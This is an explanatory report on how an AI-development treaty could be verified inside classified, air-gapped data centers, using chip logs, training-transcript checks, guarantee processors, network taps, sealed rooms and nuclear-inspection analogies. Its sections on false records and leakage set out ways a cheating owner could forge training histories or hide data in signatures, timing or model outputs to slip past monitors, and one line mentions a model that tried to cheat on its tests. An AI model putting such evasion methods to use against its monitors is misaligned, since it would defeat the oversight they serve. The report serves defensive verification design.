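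The size of a dangerous run has probably changed too. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations. Shavit expected better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for a given capability. If a treaty lowered its limit to 10²⁴ operations, the example region would again need 764 inspections a year.

Deciding which chips have to keep logs is also harder. A classified region might use AI chips for physics simulations, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for firmware to tell such work from training. Until someone finds one, some chips would need an exemption. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 800 chips can perform 10²⁵ operations in a year, so exempting 8 percent of the region's chips would leave enough of them unlogged to complete the entire forbidden run.

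Limits on the connections between chips could make exemptions safer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry a model's answers but not the data that chips exchange during training. One group would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, well below the limit, and inspectors could check its cables without seeing any code.

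### Sending the chip to the inspector

The inspector confirms the chip's serial number, which shows that the owner still has it, then reads the saved hashes, and finally checks for signs of tampering, which requires the physical chip. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation and firmware checks. However, most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be almost impossible to hide from a later inspection, particularly if the chip has tamper-evident packaging.

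The inspector can go to the data center, or the owner can ship the chip to a neutral site. Shavit expects security-conscious owners to prefer shipping because it keeps inspectors out of the building and lets the owner remove storage drives first. Disposal rules make shipping much less attractive for top-secret hardware.

The US National Security Agency sets out its rules in NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026). The manual applies to the agency's own staff and contractors, but a Defense Department checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025) also refers to it. Sanitization means removing information so thoroughly that no known technique can recover it. What this involves depends on the type of memory:

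| Part | Keeps data without power? | Approved methods include |
|---|---|---|
| The AI chip's main memory | No | Removing all power for at least an hour |
| Solid-state drives and firmware memory | Yes | Disintegrating, or burning above 500°C |
| Ordinary magnetic hard drives | Yes | Demagnetizing and then bending the disks, disintegrating, or burning above 670°C |

The 80 gigabytes that held the secret model are easy to clear, but the kilobyte that holds the treaty log is not, because it has to survive a power cut. NSA's definition of sanitization explicitly includes removing activity logs and leaving the storage device inoperable. An owner who followed the NSA manual would destroy the log before sending the chip to the inspector.

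The parties could split the inspection. An inspector would read the hashes inside the region, the owner would destroy the memory that held them, and the rest of the chip would go to the neutral site for a tamper check. This works only if the log is stored in a separate component from the processor. If both are on the same piece of silicon, destroying the log also destroys any signs of tampering.

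Other parts would need attention too. The server maker Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* lists the memory in its products, including fuses, programmable logic and startup firmware that hold no user data but keep their contents without power. NSA recommends requesting such a statement when staff can't identify a device's memory. Such a statement might persuade an officer that a board is harmless in normal use, but it couldn't rule out that an insider had hidden a secret in the firmware memory.

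The manual covers routine disposal and recycling, so a treaty would need a special procedure for giving intact hardware to foreigners. Losing the chips wouldn't be the main obstacle, because even if none of the 76 came back, the region would lose less than 1 percent of its chips a year. If the owner had to give up whole servers with eight chips each, the loss could reach 608 chips, or about 6 percent.

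### Reading the log on site

On-site inspection avoids most of these problems, although someone still has to decide which nationalities and clearances the inspectors may have. The inspectors wouldn't need to enter the server hall, because staff could switch off a server, wait an hour, and bring it to a room at the edge of the site.

The inspector should choose the serial numbers on arrival. If the list came by courier a week earlier, the owner would have time to tamper with those chips. The inspector would also have to leave any electronic reader behind, because it would have been connected to top-secret hardware. NSA (2019), a storage policy the agency has since reissued, limited magnetic and solid-state devices to a single data transfer, partly because the approved ways of sanitizing them destroy them.

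The results could be taken out on paper, since seven chips save about 21 new hashes in a month, which fit on one printed page. If each chip signed its list together with a nonce from the inspector, the verifier could later confirm that the owner's equipment hadn't altered the page.

Broken chips are a more serious gap. Owners of commercial chips can return faulty ones to the manufacturer, but a classified region may have to destroy them, along with their logs. If 5 percent of the example region's chips failed each year, the owner would destroy 500 a year, more than the 317 needed to complete the forbidden run at full speed. An owner could claim that any chip on the inspector's list with an incriminating log had already failed and been destroyed. NSA's *CMC procedures* describe a disposal service for classified hardware that issues receipts, but a receipt shows only that the chip is gone.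 The treaty would have to require owners to keep faulty chips until an inspector had read their logs.

### The training record

An inspector can't tell from a hash alone whether a run was legal, so the owner also has to produce the training transcript, which consists of the training code and settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the full weights saved during training. The owner first hands over only hashes of these items, which commit it to one version of the transcript. The owner has to do this for every run that left a hash on an inspected chip, including small ones, because a shard from a small run looks the same as a shard from a large one.

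Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so Shavit adapts proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021 that lets developers prove they trained a model. The verifier picks a few pairs of saved weights, *W*ᵢ and *W*ᵢ₊ₖ, that are *k* training steps apart. It starts from *W*ᵢ, repeats those *k* steps with the recorded data, and obtains *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the segment passes if the distance ‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ is below a small tolerance *ε*. The verifier also confirms that the rerun reproduces the shard that the chip hashed, again within a tolerance.

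Shavit would run these tests on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides accept, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The owner loads the transcript, and the cluster checks whether it matches the hashes and outputs only "passed" or "failed". If the transcript passes, the same cluster can check it against the treaty, for example by counting its operations or testing the finished model.

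An intelligence agency can't bring its transcript to a cluster in a neutral country, as a company could, because the transcript contains the model's weights and perhaps years of intercepted messages used as training data. Releasing it would be far worse than releasing the chip, so the cluster has to be inside the region or in another domestic building that officials have approved for the same secrets.

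The verifier could examine the cluster thoroughly before it enters the classified site, but might never get it back to check whether the owner had tampered with it. Shavit's ban on permanent storage would help, since most of the cluster's memory would clear within an hour of losing power. Ordinary server boards would still contain the small non-volatile parts that Supermicro lists.

The cluster wouldn't have to be large. If it repeated 1 percent of a run of 10²⁵ operations, 100 H100-class chips at the example region's efficiency would take

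10²³ ÷ (100 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days.

The courier could then bring out the one-word result, and a delay of up to a week would make little difference after a month of testing.

### False records

An owner who has broken the rules will try to invent a false training history that leads to the same weights. In the crudest version, the owner falsely claims that a snapshot contains the random weights from which training began. Researchers had published attacks that fooled the original proof-of-learning tests by the time Shavit wrote.

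Jia and colleagues set out to catch an outsider who wants credit for someone else's model. A treaty verifier has a harder problem, because a violator knows the true transcript and may use more computing to forge a false one than the original run took. Shavit therefore defines a stricter goal, proof-of-training-transcript. The test must accept true transcripts with high probability and finish within a time *J*. It must also be *F*-hard, meaning no method running in less than time *F* can turn the true transcript into a substantially different one that is likely to pass. Ideally *J* is small and *F* is so large that cheating isn't worthwhile, but Shavit leaves finding such a test to future research.

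Some precautions would make forgery harder. A treaty could require owners to start every run from a short, known random seed, which would stop them from presenting one long run as several short ones. Owners could also commit to a plan of their settings and data before training. The chip's firmware would log a hash of the plan, so they couldn't invent one afterwards to fit the snapshots. The verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. These precautions all work behind an air gap, since the hash of the plan can stay on the chip with the other hashes.

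Committing to the training data in advance has become less useful since 2023, because companies now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Nobody can list the data from those attempts before training starts, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the method to such cases.

Later work hasn't closed the gap. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an open problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the mutually trusted computers needed for reruns "a tall order". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that signed training records could show whether developers used reinforcement learning, or trained a model to follow a particular set of written principles. It concludes that checking whether a model was trained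 on such principles without exposing secrets is still an open problem.

Keeping an honest record is much easier. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that accepts a training job, runs it, and produces a signed list of hashes for the data, settings and finished model. Anyone can use the list to detect later changes to those files. The prototype handles only small classification and regression tasks on tables and images. It is also useful only if the verifier trusts the system that runs the job, and in a classified region that system belongs to the region's owner.

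### Detecting tampering

Hardware that reliably showed signs of tampering would let inspectors trust the log even if they didn't trust the owner. Baker and colleagues list such hardware as unfinished too. Someone still has to design and manufacture tamper-proof server enclosures, and researchers need a way to compare a scanned chip with its published design to find hidden changes.

FlexHEG would respond to tampering as well as leave evidence of it. Ansari describes an enclosure that detects intrusion and erases the device's secrets, if necessary by permanently blowing fuses. An owner who opened it would lose the key needed to sign false logs. But a knock or a faulty sensor can also trigger the enclosure's response, and an inspector who arrives a month later may not be able to tell an accident from an attack.

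The number of chips with erased keys would help inspectors tell accidents from violations. If false alarms caused one chip in a thousand to erase its keys each year, the example region would have about ten accidental erasures a year. A year-long run of 10²⁵ operations needs at least 317 chips, so inspectors could accept about ten erasures a year and treat hundreds as a violation.

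## Monitoring devices inside the region that release only hashes or verdicts

Unlike a visiting inspector, a monitoring device could stay in a classified region permanently, examine secret evidence there, and release only a hash or a short verdict. Of the two main proposals, FlexHEG adds a protected processor to each AI chip, and both sides have to trust that processor. The other, described in a 2026 working draft, copies the chips' network traffic and checks samples of it in a sealed room, where each side relies on its own computers.

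### A guarantee processor beside every chip

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call FlexHEG's protected processor a guarantee processor. It produces claims about the AI chip's past or future behavior that outsiders can verify. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) lists the parts that would go with it: an interlock to the AI chip, a secure enclosure, and a mechanism that disables the device.

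Aarne and Petrie suggest installing these devices in government and even military data centers. Such a data center could be fully air-gapped, with only minimal statements of compliance leaving the high side. A statement from the example region might read: "In week 14, no training run in this region exceeded 10²⁴ operations." The message would be under 300 characters, including a signature and a nonce from the last courier visit.

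Security officers could read the sentence, and a data guard could block anything not in the agreed format. The sentence would also hide the region's workload, since a region running at a tenth of its capacity would send the same one as a region at full capacity. The signature is riskier because nobody can read it. Many signature methods use a random number, and a rigged processor could choose that number to encode a few bytes of stolen data. The parties should therefore pick a method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

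Ansari's examples of other possible statements are that a model took a particular safety test with a particular result, or that its developer didn't train it on a prohibited dataset. Aarne and Petrie add that a government could use verified records to warn its rivals about a model that had tried to cheat on its tests. Without proof, the rivals might suspect that the warning was a trick to slow them down.

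No processor could sign the sample statement alone. If all 10,000 chips share a run of 10²⁴ operations, each contributes only 10²⁰, about three days' work. The processors would have to exchange totals for each run and add them up. The verifier also has to know that every chip was included. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chips and data centers, so the region's owner would probably have to disclose the number of chips at least once.

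A weekly courier is fast enough for these statements, because the processors check the chips all week and report the result on Monday. If the region broke the rule on a Tuesday, the verifier would find out six days later, when no valid statement arrived.

### Who has to trust the processor

The owner has to trust that the processor won't leak secrets or disable chips without cause, and the verifier has to trust that it won't sign false statements. Both need confidence in the processor's design and in the factory that makes it.

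The quickest option is to adapt an existing security chip. Aarne and Petrie expect that commercial designs won't be secure enough, because chipmakers are in a hurry and plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state. Open-source designs are easier to examine, but a designer can still hide a subtle weakness in them. They mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A joint design would make a weakness harder to hide, because engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to the other.

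If the two sides can't work together, each could build its own processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs didn't match. Both sides would still have to trust one part, the enclosure that protects the comparison. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one side's enclosure inside the other's.

They would also station staff from each bloc in the factory, have an independent party test every processor, and examine about one finished device in 1,000 much more closely. That sample may be too small for the example region, where about 800 chips could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations in a year. If a manufacturer doctored the processors for 800 chips, the sample would have only a 55 percent chance of including at least one doctored processor, and the laboratory would still have to notice the change. Distributing devices to customers at random would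 help, because the manufacturer couldn't steer a doctored batch to its own government.

The owner of the example region can't buy this hardware off the shelf. Baker and colleagues class FlexHEG with network taps. They expect that some versions could be fitted to existing chips, but that the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. The H100 has Confidential Computing on the AI chip itself. Ansari considers this the most relevant existing feature, but says such features still need research and development before a treaty could rely on them.

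### The case against mutually trusted chips

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to processors that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. This sabotage is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

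*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues that also found that no single method of checking a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

The two approaches overlap, since Aarne and Petrie's paired processors also let each side rely on its own chip. They differ in how they protect the comparison. FlexHEG needs an enclosure that stays secure even if its owner has years to tamper with it unobserved. Cankaya doubts that anyone will build one soon and instead proposes using cameras, sensors or guards to monitor the equipment, everyone who enters the data center and every device they touch.

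For a classified region, the draft moves the political problem of foreign inspection from the chip factory to the data center. A government could let foreign inspectors into a chip factory without showing them any secrets, but it would be far more reluctant to let them watch a top-secret data center around the clock. FlexHEG would therefore suit classified regions better if its enclosure worked, but the draft relies less on hardware that nobody knows how to build.

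### One request from the tap to the verdict

Cankaya and colleagues would put their monitoring device where a data center connects to the outside world. The example region has no such connection, so the device's taps have to go around smaller groups of chips inside it. They suggest that groups used for running models could contain a few hundred chips each, so the example region could have 40 groups of 250. At the region's usual efficiency, one group would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

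Suppose an analyst asks a model in one of these groups to summarize an intercepted message. In Cankaya's draft, the request would go through these steps:

1. The request enters the group over its only link to the rest of the region, and the answer comes out the same way. The tap copies both, mixed with file transfers, logins and other people's requests.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in batches without interpreting it. It adds no timestamps, because a dishonest tap could hide data in their last digits.
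3. The hashes leave over an optical fiber that divides in two, so the owner and the verifier receive the same signal. Each records when the hashes arrive.
4. The owner computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The owner stores the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest that matches the hashes to particular requests and files.
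6. Perhaps months later, the verifier picks one of the hashes at random and sends a challenge over a one-way link into a sealed room on the owner's site.
7. The owner gives the sealed room the original traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation, including the model's weights, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together.
8. The room contains three small clusters of computers. The owner trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hash, reruns the model, and looks for violations.
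9. If the clusters agree, the result goes to both sides. It may contain only the challenged hash if everything was in order, or the hashes of the suspicious data if it wasn't.

If the owner can't produce traffic that matches the hash, the owner fails the challenge. If the rerun gives a different answer, the owner may have declared the wrong model, or the equipment may be faulty. If the clusters disagree, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins.

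These checks could expose a secretly trained model when someone starts using it, because the declared model wouldn't reproduce the secret model's answers. Catching the training itself is harder. Chips that train together exchange enormous amounts of data, so the verifier needs either one boundary around all the chips in the run or taps on their fastest links. Cankaya expects that these taps would have to sample the traffic instead of recording all of it.

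### How each side checks the other's equipment

The taps and one of the clusters belong to the verifier but handle the owner's secrets. The draft lets the owner observe everything these devices send, using optical parts simple enough for both sides to inspect.

The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together so that light from one continues into both. It has no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. An owner who puts one on the tap's outgoing fiber receives exactly the signal that goes to the verifier. This also helps the officers who review outgoing disks, because they can't judge a hash by reading it but can recompute it on their own computer.

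Challenges enter the sealed room through a data diode, and the owner can add splitters to watch for any light traveling backwards.

The verifier's tap could send a correct hash but hide a message in the exact color or timing of the light, which a splitter wouldn't reveal. The owner therefore converts the signal to electricity and sends it again with its own laser, on its own schedule, which removes anything hidden in the light. The owner could change the hash in the process, so another splitter returns a copy of the re-sent signal to the verifier's tap, which compares it with the original.

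Cankaya and colleagues apply the same idea to network traffic leaving the chips. Ordinary network messages contain arbitrary numbers that an owner could use to smuggle out results, so their device overwrites them with random values. If either side chose these values alone, it could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose honestly.

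In the sealed room, the verifier can use AI chips it doesn't trust. A small, simple computer that it does trust gives the chips the input but not the owner's claimed answer, so they can't fake a match.

Bringing a Chinese tap and a Chinese computer into an American top-secret region would still be difficult. Encryption could help with the tap, which Cankaya and colleagues say can hash encrypted traffic if the owner keeps the keys for later checks. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also proposes a device that records only commitments to encrypted traffic. The computers in the sealed room would still have to process decrypted secrets, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter there. But the room may need only three server racks, so the owner could guard it much more closely than the rest of the data center.

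### One combined hash a week

The draft assumes that hashes flow out continuously. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an AI chip produces up to 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, and that each token can take up about 200 bytes on the network. At those rates, the example region's 10,000 chips would send out 4 gigabytes per second, or 2.4 petabytes a week. If the taps made one hash per megabyte, they would produce 4,000 hashes per second, or 77 gigabytes a week. Security officers would be unlikely to let that much unreadable data leave the region.

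The taps could combine the hashes into a single value, so only 32 bytes would have to leave the site each week. But an owner who controlled the stored hashes could run a forbidden job on Wednesday, invent harmless traffic to replace the job's on Saturday, and compute the weekly hash from the false records. Continuous export would prevent this because the real hashes would already have left the site.

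A sealed recorder inside the region could take the verifier's place. Cankaya asks whether the verifier might need a proxy in or near the owner's facility, and the recorder would be one. It would receive hashes from the taps all week and combine them as follows:

*s*ₙ = *H*(*s*ₙ₋₁, *t*ₙ, *h*ₙ)

Here *h*ₙ is the combined hash of all traffic in minute *n*, *t*ₙ is the time on the recorder's clock, and *s*ₙ₋₁ is the result from the minute before. The first value, *s*₀, is a nonce that the courier brings on Monday. After 10,080 minutes, the recorder signs the last value for the courier to take away. Changing, removing or reordering any traffic would change that value.

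The formula alone doesn't prevent forgery, because an owner could recompute a false chain for the whole week in seconds. The recorder must keep its signing key secret and never go back to an earlier minute. It also needs a battery to keep its clock running during a power cut. Rounding the time to the minute lets the owner check it and leaves no spare digits in which the recorder could hide data. The signature adds 64 bytes and should again be of a kind that allows only one valid value.

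Weekly export therefore makes the verifier depend on tamper-resistant hardware, which the draft tries to avoid. An owner who broke into the recorder on Sunday could rewrite all of that week's records. Earlier weeks would be safe because their hashes would already be outside the region. Recording hourly hashes wouldn't help if all 168 left on the same disk on Monday.

Challenges also have to work differently, because the verifier no longer has the individual hashes to choose from. It could instead send in a random number for selecting records inside the sealed room. If the analyst makes the request on a Tuesday, the combined hash leaves six days later, the random number comes in with the next courier, and the verdict leaves with the one after that. The whole check takes 20 days, but could take 13 if the courier handed over the random number as soon as the hash was outside. The delay does little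 harm once the hash has left.

### A courier or a one-way link out

A one-way outbound link would give the owner less time to rewrite records. The table shows how much time an owner who had broken into the recorder would have, and how much computing the example region could do in that time.

| Way out | Hashes per week, without signatures | Time to rewrite records | Operations in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
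| Courier, one hash a week | 32 bytes | Up to 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| One-way link, one hash an hour | 5.4 kilobytes | Up to 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²² |
| One-way link, one hash a minute | 323 kilobytes | Up to 1 minute | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| One-way link, every hash at once | 77 gigabytes | Almost none | Almost none |

An hourly hash looks like the best compromise. It would cut the time available for rewriting by a factor of 168 compared with a weekly hash, and the region would send out only about 16 kilobytes a week, including signatures. The owner could recompute each hash before transmitting it with its own laser, and could limit the link's speed so that nothing else would fit.

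The link would still be a permanent connection from a top-secret network to the outside, and officials would have to approve it. If they refused, an officer could walk to the gate once a day and hand the verifier's representative a printed line. Even without a connection, that would shorten the rewriting time to one day.

A link would also carry alarms. Cankaya proposes sensors that detect suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers and send the verifier only an alarm if there is a violation. If a sensor is triggered on a Tuesday, a courier can't deliver the alarm until the following Monday, when the evidence may be gone. With an hourly link, the verifier would also notice within an hour if the recorder stopped reporting.

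### What can still leak

The owner worries that secrets will reach the verifier. Even if every verdict is a single word, a cluster in the sealed room could be rigged to give a wrong answer. The clusters would then disagree, no verdict would leave, and the verifier would learn one bit from the missing verdict, enough to answer a yes-or-no question about the region's work. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on how many such faults to tolerate before they investigate.

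The courier's schedule makes this leak smaller. If the region releases one verdict every Monday, deliberate faults can reveal at most 52 bits a year, and the time of release reveals nothing. With an outbound link, the owner's re-sending equipment would have to remove any information carried in the timing.

The verifier has the opposite worry, that the results of undeclared work will leave the monitored chips unnoticed. In the example region, these results wouldn't have to go abroad, only past the taps to an analyst in the same building. Cankaya and colleagues expect three channels to remain after their device has cleaned up the traffic:

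- The timing and order of messages can carry information. Sending a fixed number of messages in a fixed order removes most of it.
- Faked breakdowns can carry information too, but very little. At normal failure rates, the example region could hide about 60 bits a day this way.
- The model's answers are the largest channel. Small rounding differences between the original computation and the rerun force the verifier to accept slightly different answers, which leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token.

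If all 10,000 chips ran at full speed and the owner controlled every answer, that last channel would carry 2 megabits per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could get past the taps in about 46 days. Exact reruns would close most of this channel. Cankaya and colleagues point out that many systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests stay the same, so the owner mainly has to record these details.

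Data could also bypass the taps through radio signals and power lines. Cankaya thinks filters, shielding and jamming could realistically hold such leaks below a kilobit per second, but not eliminate them. Top-secret buildings already limit signals that could reach a spy outside. A treaty would need a second barrier inside the building, between the monitored chips and the owner's staff.

Work whose results never leave the chips doesn't show up in the taps. A verifier could compare the declared work with the region's power use, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that the power hidden work needs depends partly on its number formats and data, which a meter can't detect. The verifier could rerun the declared work to measure how much energy it should take, but the verifier's chips and cooling would differ from the owner's. Power readings also reveal when a region is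 busy, so they should go to the sealed room and not to the verifier.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would make the sealed room unnecessary. This cryptographic method lets the owner prove that a particular computation gave a particular result without revealing its private inputs. The owner could prove that an approved model had produced the traffic behind a hash, and no foreign computer would handle the decrypted traffic. The region would still need taps or another trustworthy source of hashes.

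These proofs take a lot of computing. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya considers random checks useful once a verifier can run hundreds or thousands of them in each audit period. For the example region, 1,000 such proofs a week would need two A100s. Cankaya extrapolates that a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long per proof, so the same number of proofs would need 14. If that extrapolation holds, the computing load looks manageable for a region with 10,000 chips.

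The technical gaps are more serious. Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, but AI chips use rounded decimals, and nobody has yet built a proof that reproduces the rounding exactly. Standard systems also require the owner to publish the model's architecture, which an intelligence agency may want to keep secret. Researchers have found a way to hide it, but only for a simpler type of neural network. Cankaya therefore treats the proofs as a plan B that would replace the sealed room if they mature.

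### Costs and tests so far

Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. If each chip in the example region cost $40,000 with its share of the server, the region's hardware would cost $400 million, so these limits would be $40 million and $4 million. In the draft, Cankaya also aims to have the equipment installed within weeks or months. Ordinary parts might be available that quickly, but officials would also have to approve foreign equipment in a top-secret region.

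Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues tested their gateway only in simulation, where it handled about 39 megabits per second. The example region could produce 32 gigabits per second, about 800 times as much. Cankaya's team expects a hardware version to close this gap, since other researchers have already built a device that cleans up traffic on 100-gigabit links. That device used a reprogrammable network switch, however, and Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a version with its functions fixed in the circuits. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* argues that taps can be simple enough to inspect physically if they only collect evidence and leave the analysis to other computers.

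Other parts have had small tests. Cankaya reproduced the exact arithmetic of a 4-billion-parameter model in software, but hasn't optimized the program for speed. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying whether splitters work on the fastest data center links. It has also run first experiments on memory wiping, in which a verifier fills a computer's memory with random data to leave no room for a hidden model, then checks that the data is still there. Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector that uses readings such as power and temperature to judge whether chips are training a model or running one. The *Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposal so far includes only a plan for a prototype.

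### Problems the draft leaves open

Cankaya lists several unanswered practical questions, including how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how much traffic each hash should cover. Like any device that must first be installed, Cankaya and colleagues' gateway does not cover undeclared data centers.

The hardest problem may be deciding what caused a failed check. A mismatch could come from cheating, a random memory error, or a mistake in the screening software. If false alarms are common, a cheating party can dismiss a real violation as another malfunction. Cankaya wants the parties to measure typical errors before they rely on the system, and to agree on how an investigation should proceed. In the example region, every question would have to wait for the courier. Five rounds of questions would take at least five weeks, during which the region could perform another 1.2 × 10²⁵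 operations.

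## How nuclear agreements handle closed sites and military exemptions

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades with evidence that arrives late or omits the most sensitive details. Some of their methods would suit a classified cloud region because they work without a network connection. Nuclear agreements also let a state withdraw material from inspection for certain military uses, and armed forces would probably ask for the same exemption for their chips.

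### Instruments that work between visits

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors can't stay at every site, so they leave cameras, radiation detectors and seals there. In 2023 the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras, verified 26,000 seals, and monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission. At other facilities, the instruments store their data until an inspector collects it.

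The agency's modern cameras sign each picture with a key kept inside a tamper-indicating housing. An inspector who collects the pictures weeks later can tell whether anyone has altered them, and a gap in the sequence shows that some are missing. Similarly, an electronic seal has a loop of optical fiber that runs through a lid or door, and it records the time whenever someone opens the loop.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring cameras don't need a network connection. When Iran claimed that hackers could use the cameras to spy on it, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, showed journalists a sample. According to the Jerusalem Post, he explained that the camera isn't connected to any general network or computer, has its own data storage and batteries, and shows traces of any physical tampering.

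How long inspectors can wait for data depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of enough fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium for one bomb within about a month. It allows three months for such material in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The IAEA (2026) reports that it reminded Iran of the agency's timeliness goal for detecting such losses in July 2025, while trying to restart inspections after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

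For chips, a month is a long delay. The example region could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations between two monthly inspections.

Stored data is also useless if the inspectors never receive it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Information Gap on Iran's Nuclear Activities is Getting Bigger, IAEA Warns* (2022) reports that Iran began withholding recordings from some of the agency's cameras in February 2021 and shut down 27 cameras in June 2022. Grossi said the agency would have to determine whether the data recorded between February 21, 2021 and June 8, 2022 was complete and accurate. Even then, it would need further checks and Iran's own records. In those 472 days, the example region could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A treaty that leaves data on the owner's premises should therefore set a date after which withholding it counts as a violation.

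Equipment failures have been a much smaller problem. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports availability above 99.9 percent for cameras, detectors, unattended systems and electronic seals in the year to June 2025. This figure is based on failures per use, so it doesn't show how long failed devices stayed out of service. The agency attributes the high availability to spare components and preventive maintenance. It also says the equipment preserved the agency's knowledge of nuclear material at sites that inspectors had trouble reaching, particularly in Ukraine.

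A classified region could use the same cameras and seals to protect the few devices that a verifier depends on, such as a landmark server, a sealed recorder or a container of spare licenses. They could also confirm that the declared chips stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the chips in a data center and install cameras to check that none leaves. States could begin this immediately if they granted access.

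With eight chips per server and four servers per rack, the example region has about 313 racks. Sealing every rack would take about 1 percent as many seals as the IAEA verified in 2023. Some newer equipment would also be easier for security officers to accept. Inspectors used to return many seals to headquarters to be checked, but the IAEA is introducing a type they can check on the spot, so the seals don't have to leave the building. The IAEA has also installed laser curtains at five facilities in four states. These detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each container of spent fuel. A laser curtain could also surround several rows of racks.

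The pictures would be harder to release than the seal records because they would show cleared staff and secret equipment. If 20 cameras each took a picture every five minutes, officers would have to review 40,320 pictures a week. Inspectors would probably have to view them inside the region. Software could shorten the work, as it already does for IAEA surveillance at seven Canadian facilities, but both sides would then have to trust the software.

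The weakness of the comparison is that nuclear material persists between visits. If a camera in a fuel store fails for a week, inspectors can return to count and measure the fuel again. Months after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA was still seeking a special report on the country's enriched uranium, which it had reason to expect still existed. The chips in the example region can do a week of undeclared work while a recorder is broken and look the same afterwards. The owner could then copy the resulting model onto a small drive and delete the original, and no measurement of the building would reveal the copy.

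Inspectors who had lost a week of records could still confirm that 10,000 chips were present, but not what the chips had done that week. The hashes that Shavit would store on each chip are therefore a valuable second record, because they don't depend on the failed recorder.

### Missile recordings handed over by diplomats

Under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side gave the other recordings of telemetry from missile tests. Telemetry is the data a missile broadcasts during a test flight to receivers on the ground or at sea, such as its acceleration, its temperatures and when its stages separate.

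The earlier START treaty required telemetry recordings from every test of a long-range missile because it limited some properties that outsiders could best work out from that data. One was throw-weight, the weight a missile can carry. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) explains that New START had no such limits and did not need telemetry for verification. The two countries kept a smaller exchange of at most five launches a year on each side to promote openness.

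The U.S. Department of Defense publishes the annex that governed the exchange, which went like this:

1. Before a launch that it might later share, a country announced the radio frequencies it would use. It could not encrypt that telemetry or obstruct its reception, though it could hide the telemetry from other launches.
2. Early in the following year, a joint commission agreed on the number of launches to share, and each country chose which of its own launches to include.
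3. Within 60 days, both countries handed over their recordings simultaneously through diplomatic channels.
4. Each recording came with a summary and a description of the data format, down to the order of the bits.
5. If a recording was incomplete or unreadable, the recipient could object, and the sender had to explain the fault or provide a replacement.

The sender also had to demonstrate the playback equipment, offer it for sale and train up to 14 of the other side's staff to use it. Under the earlier treaty, a sender had 30 days to respond to a complaint about a tape, according to the protocol reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* shows that START also barred the recipient from publishing the data.

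The countries protected the most sensitive telemetry, which comes from the reentry vehicles that carry the warheads, by not exchanging it. Under an agreement by the Bilateral Consultative Commission (2012), the joint body that ran the exchange, the recording starts when the first stage ignites. It normally ends with the command to separate from the missile's final stage either the mechanism that releases the warheads or the first of any other objects on board.

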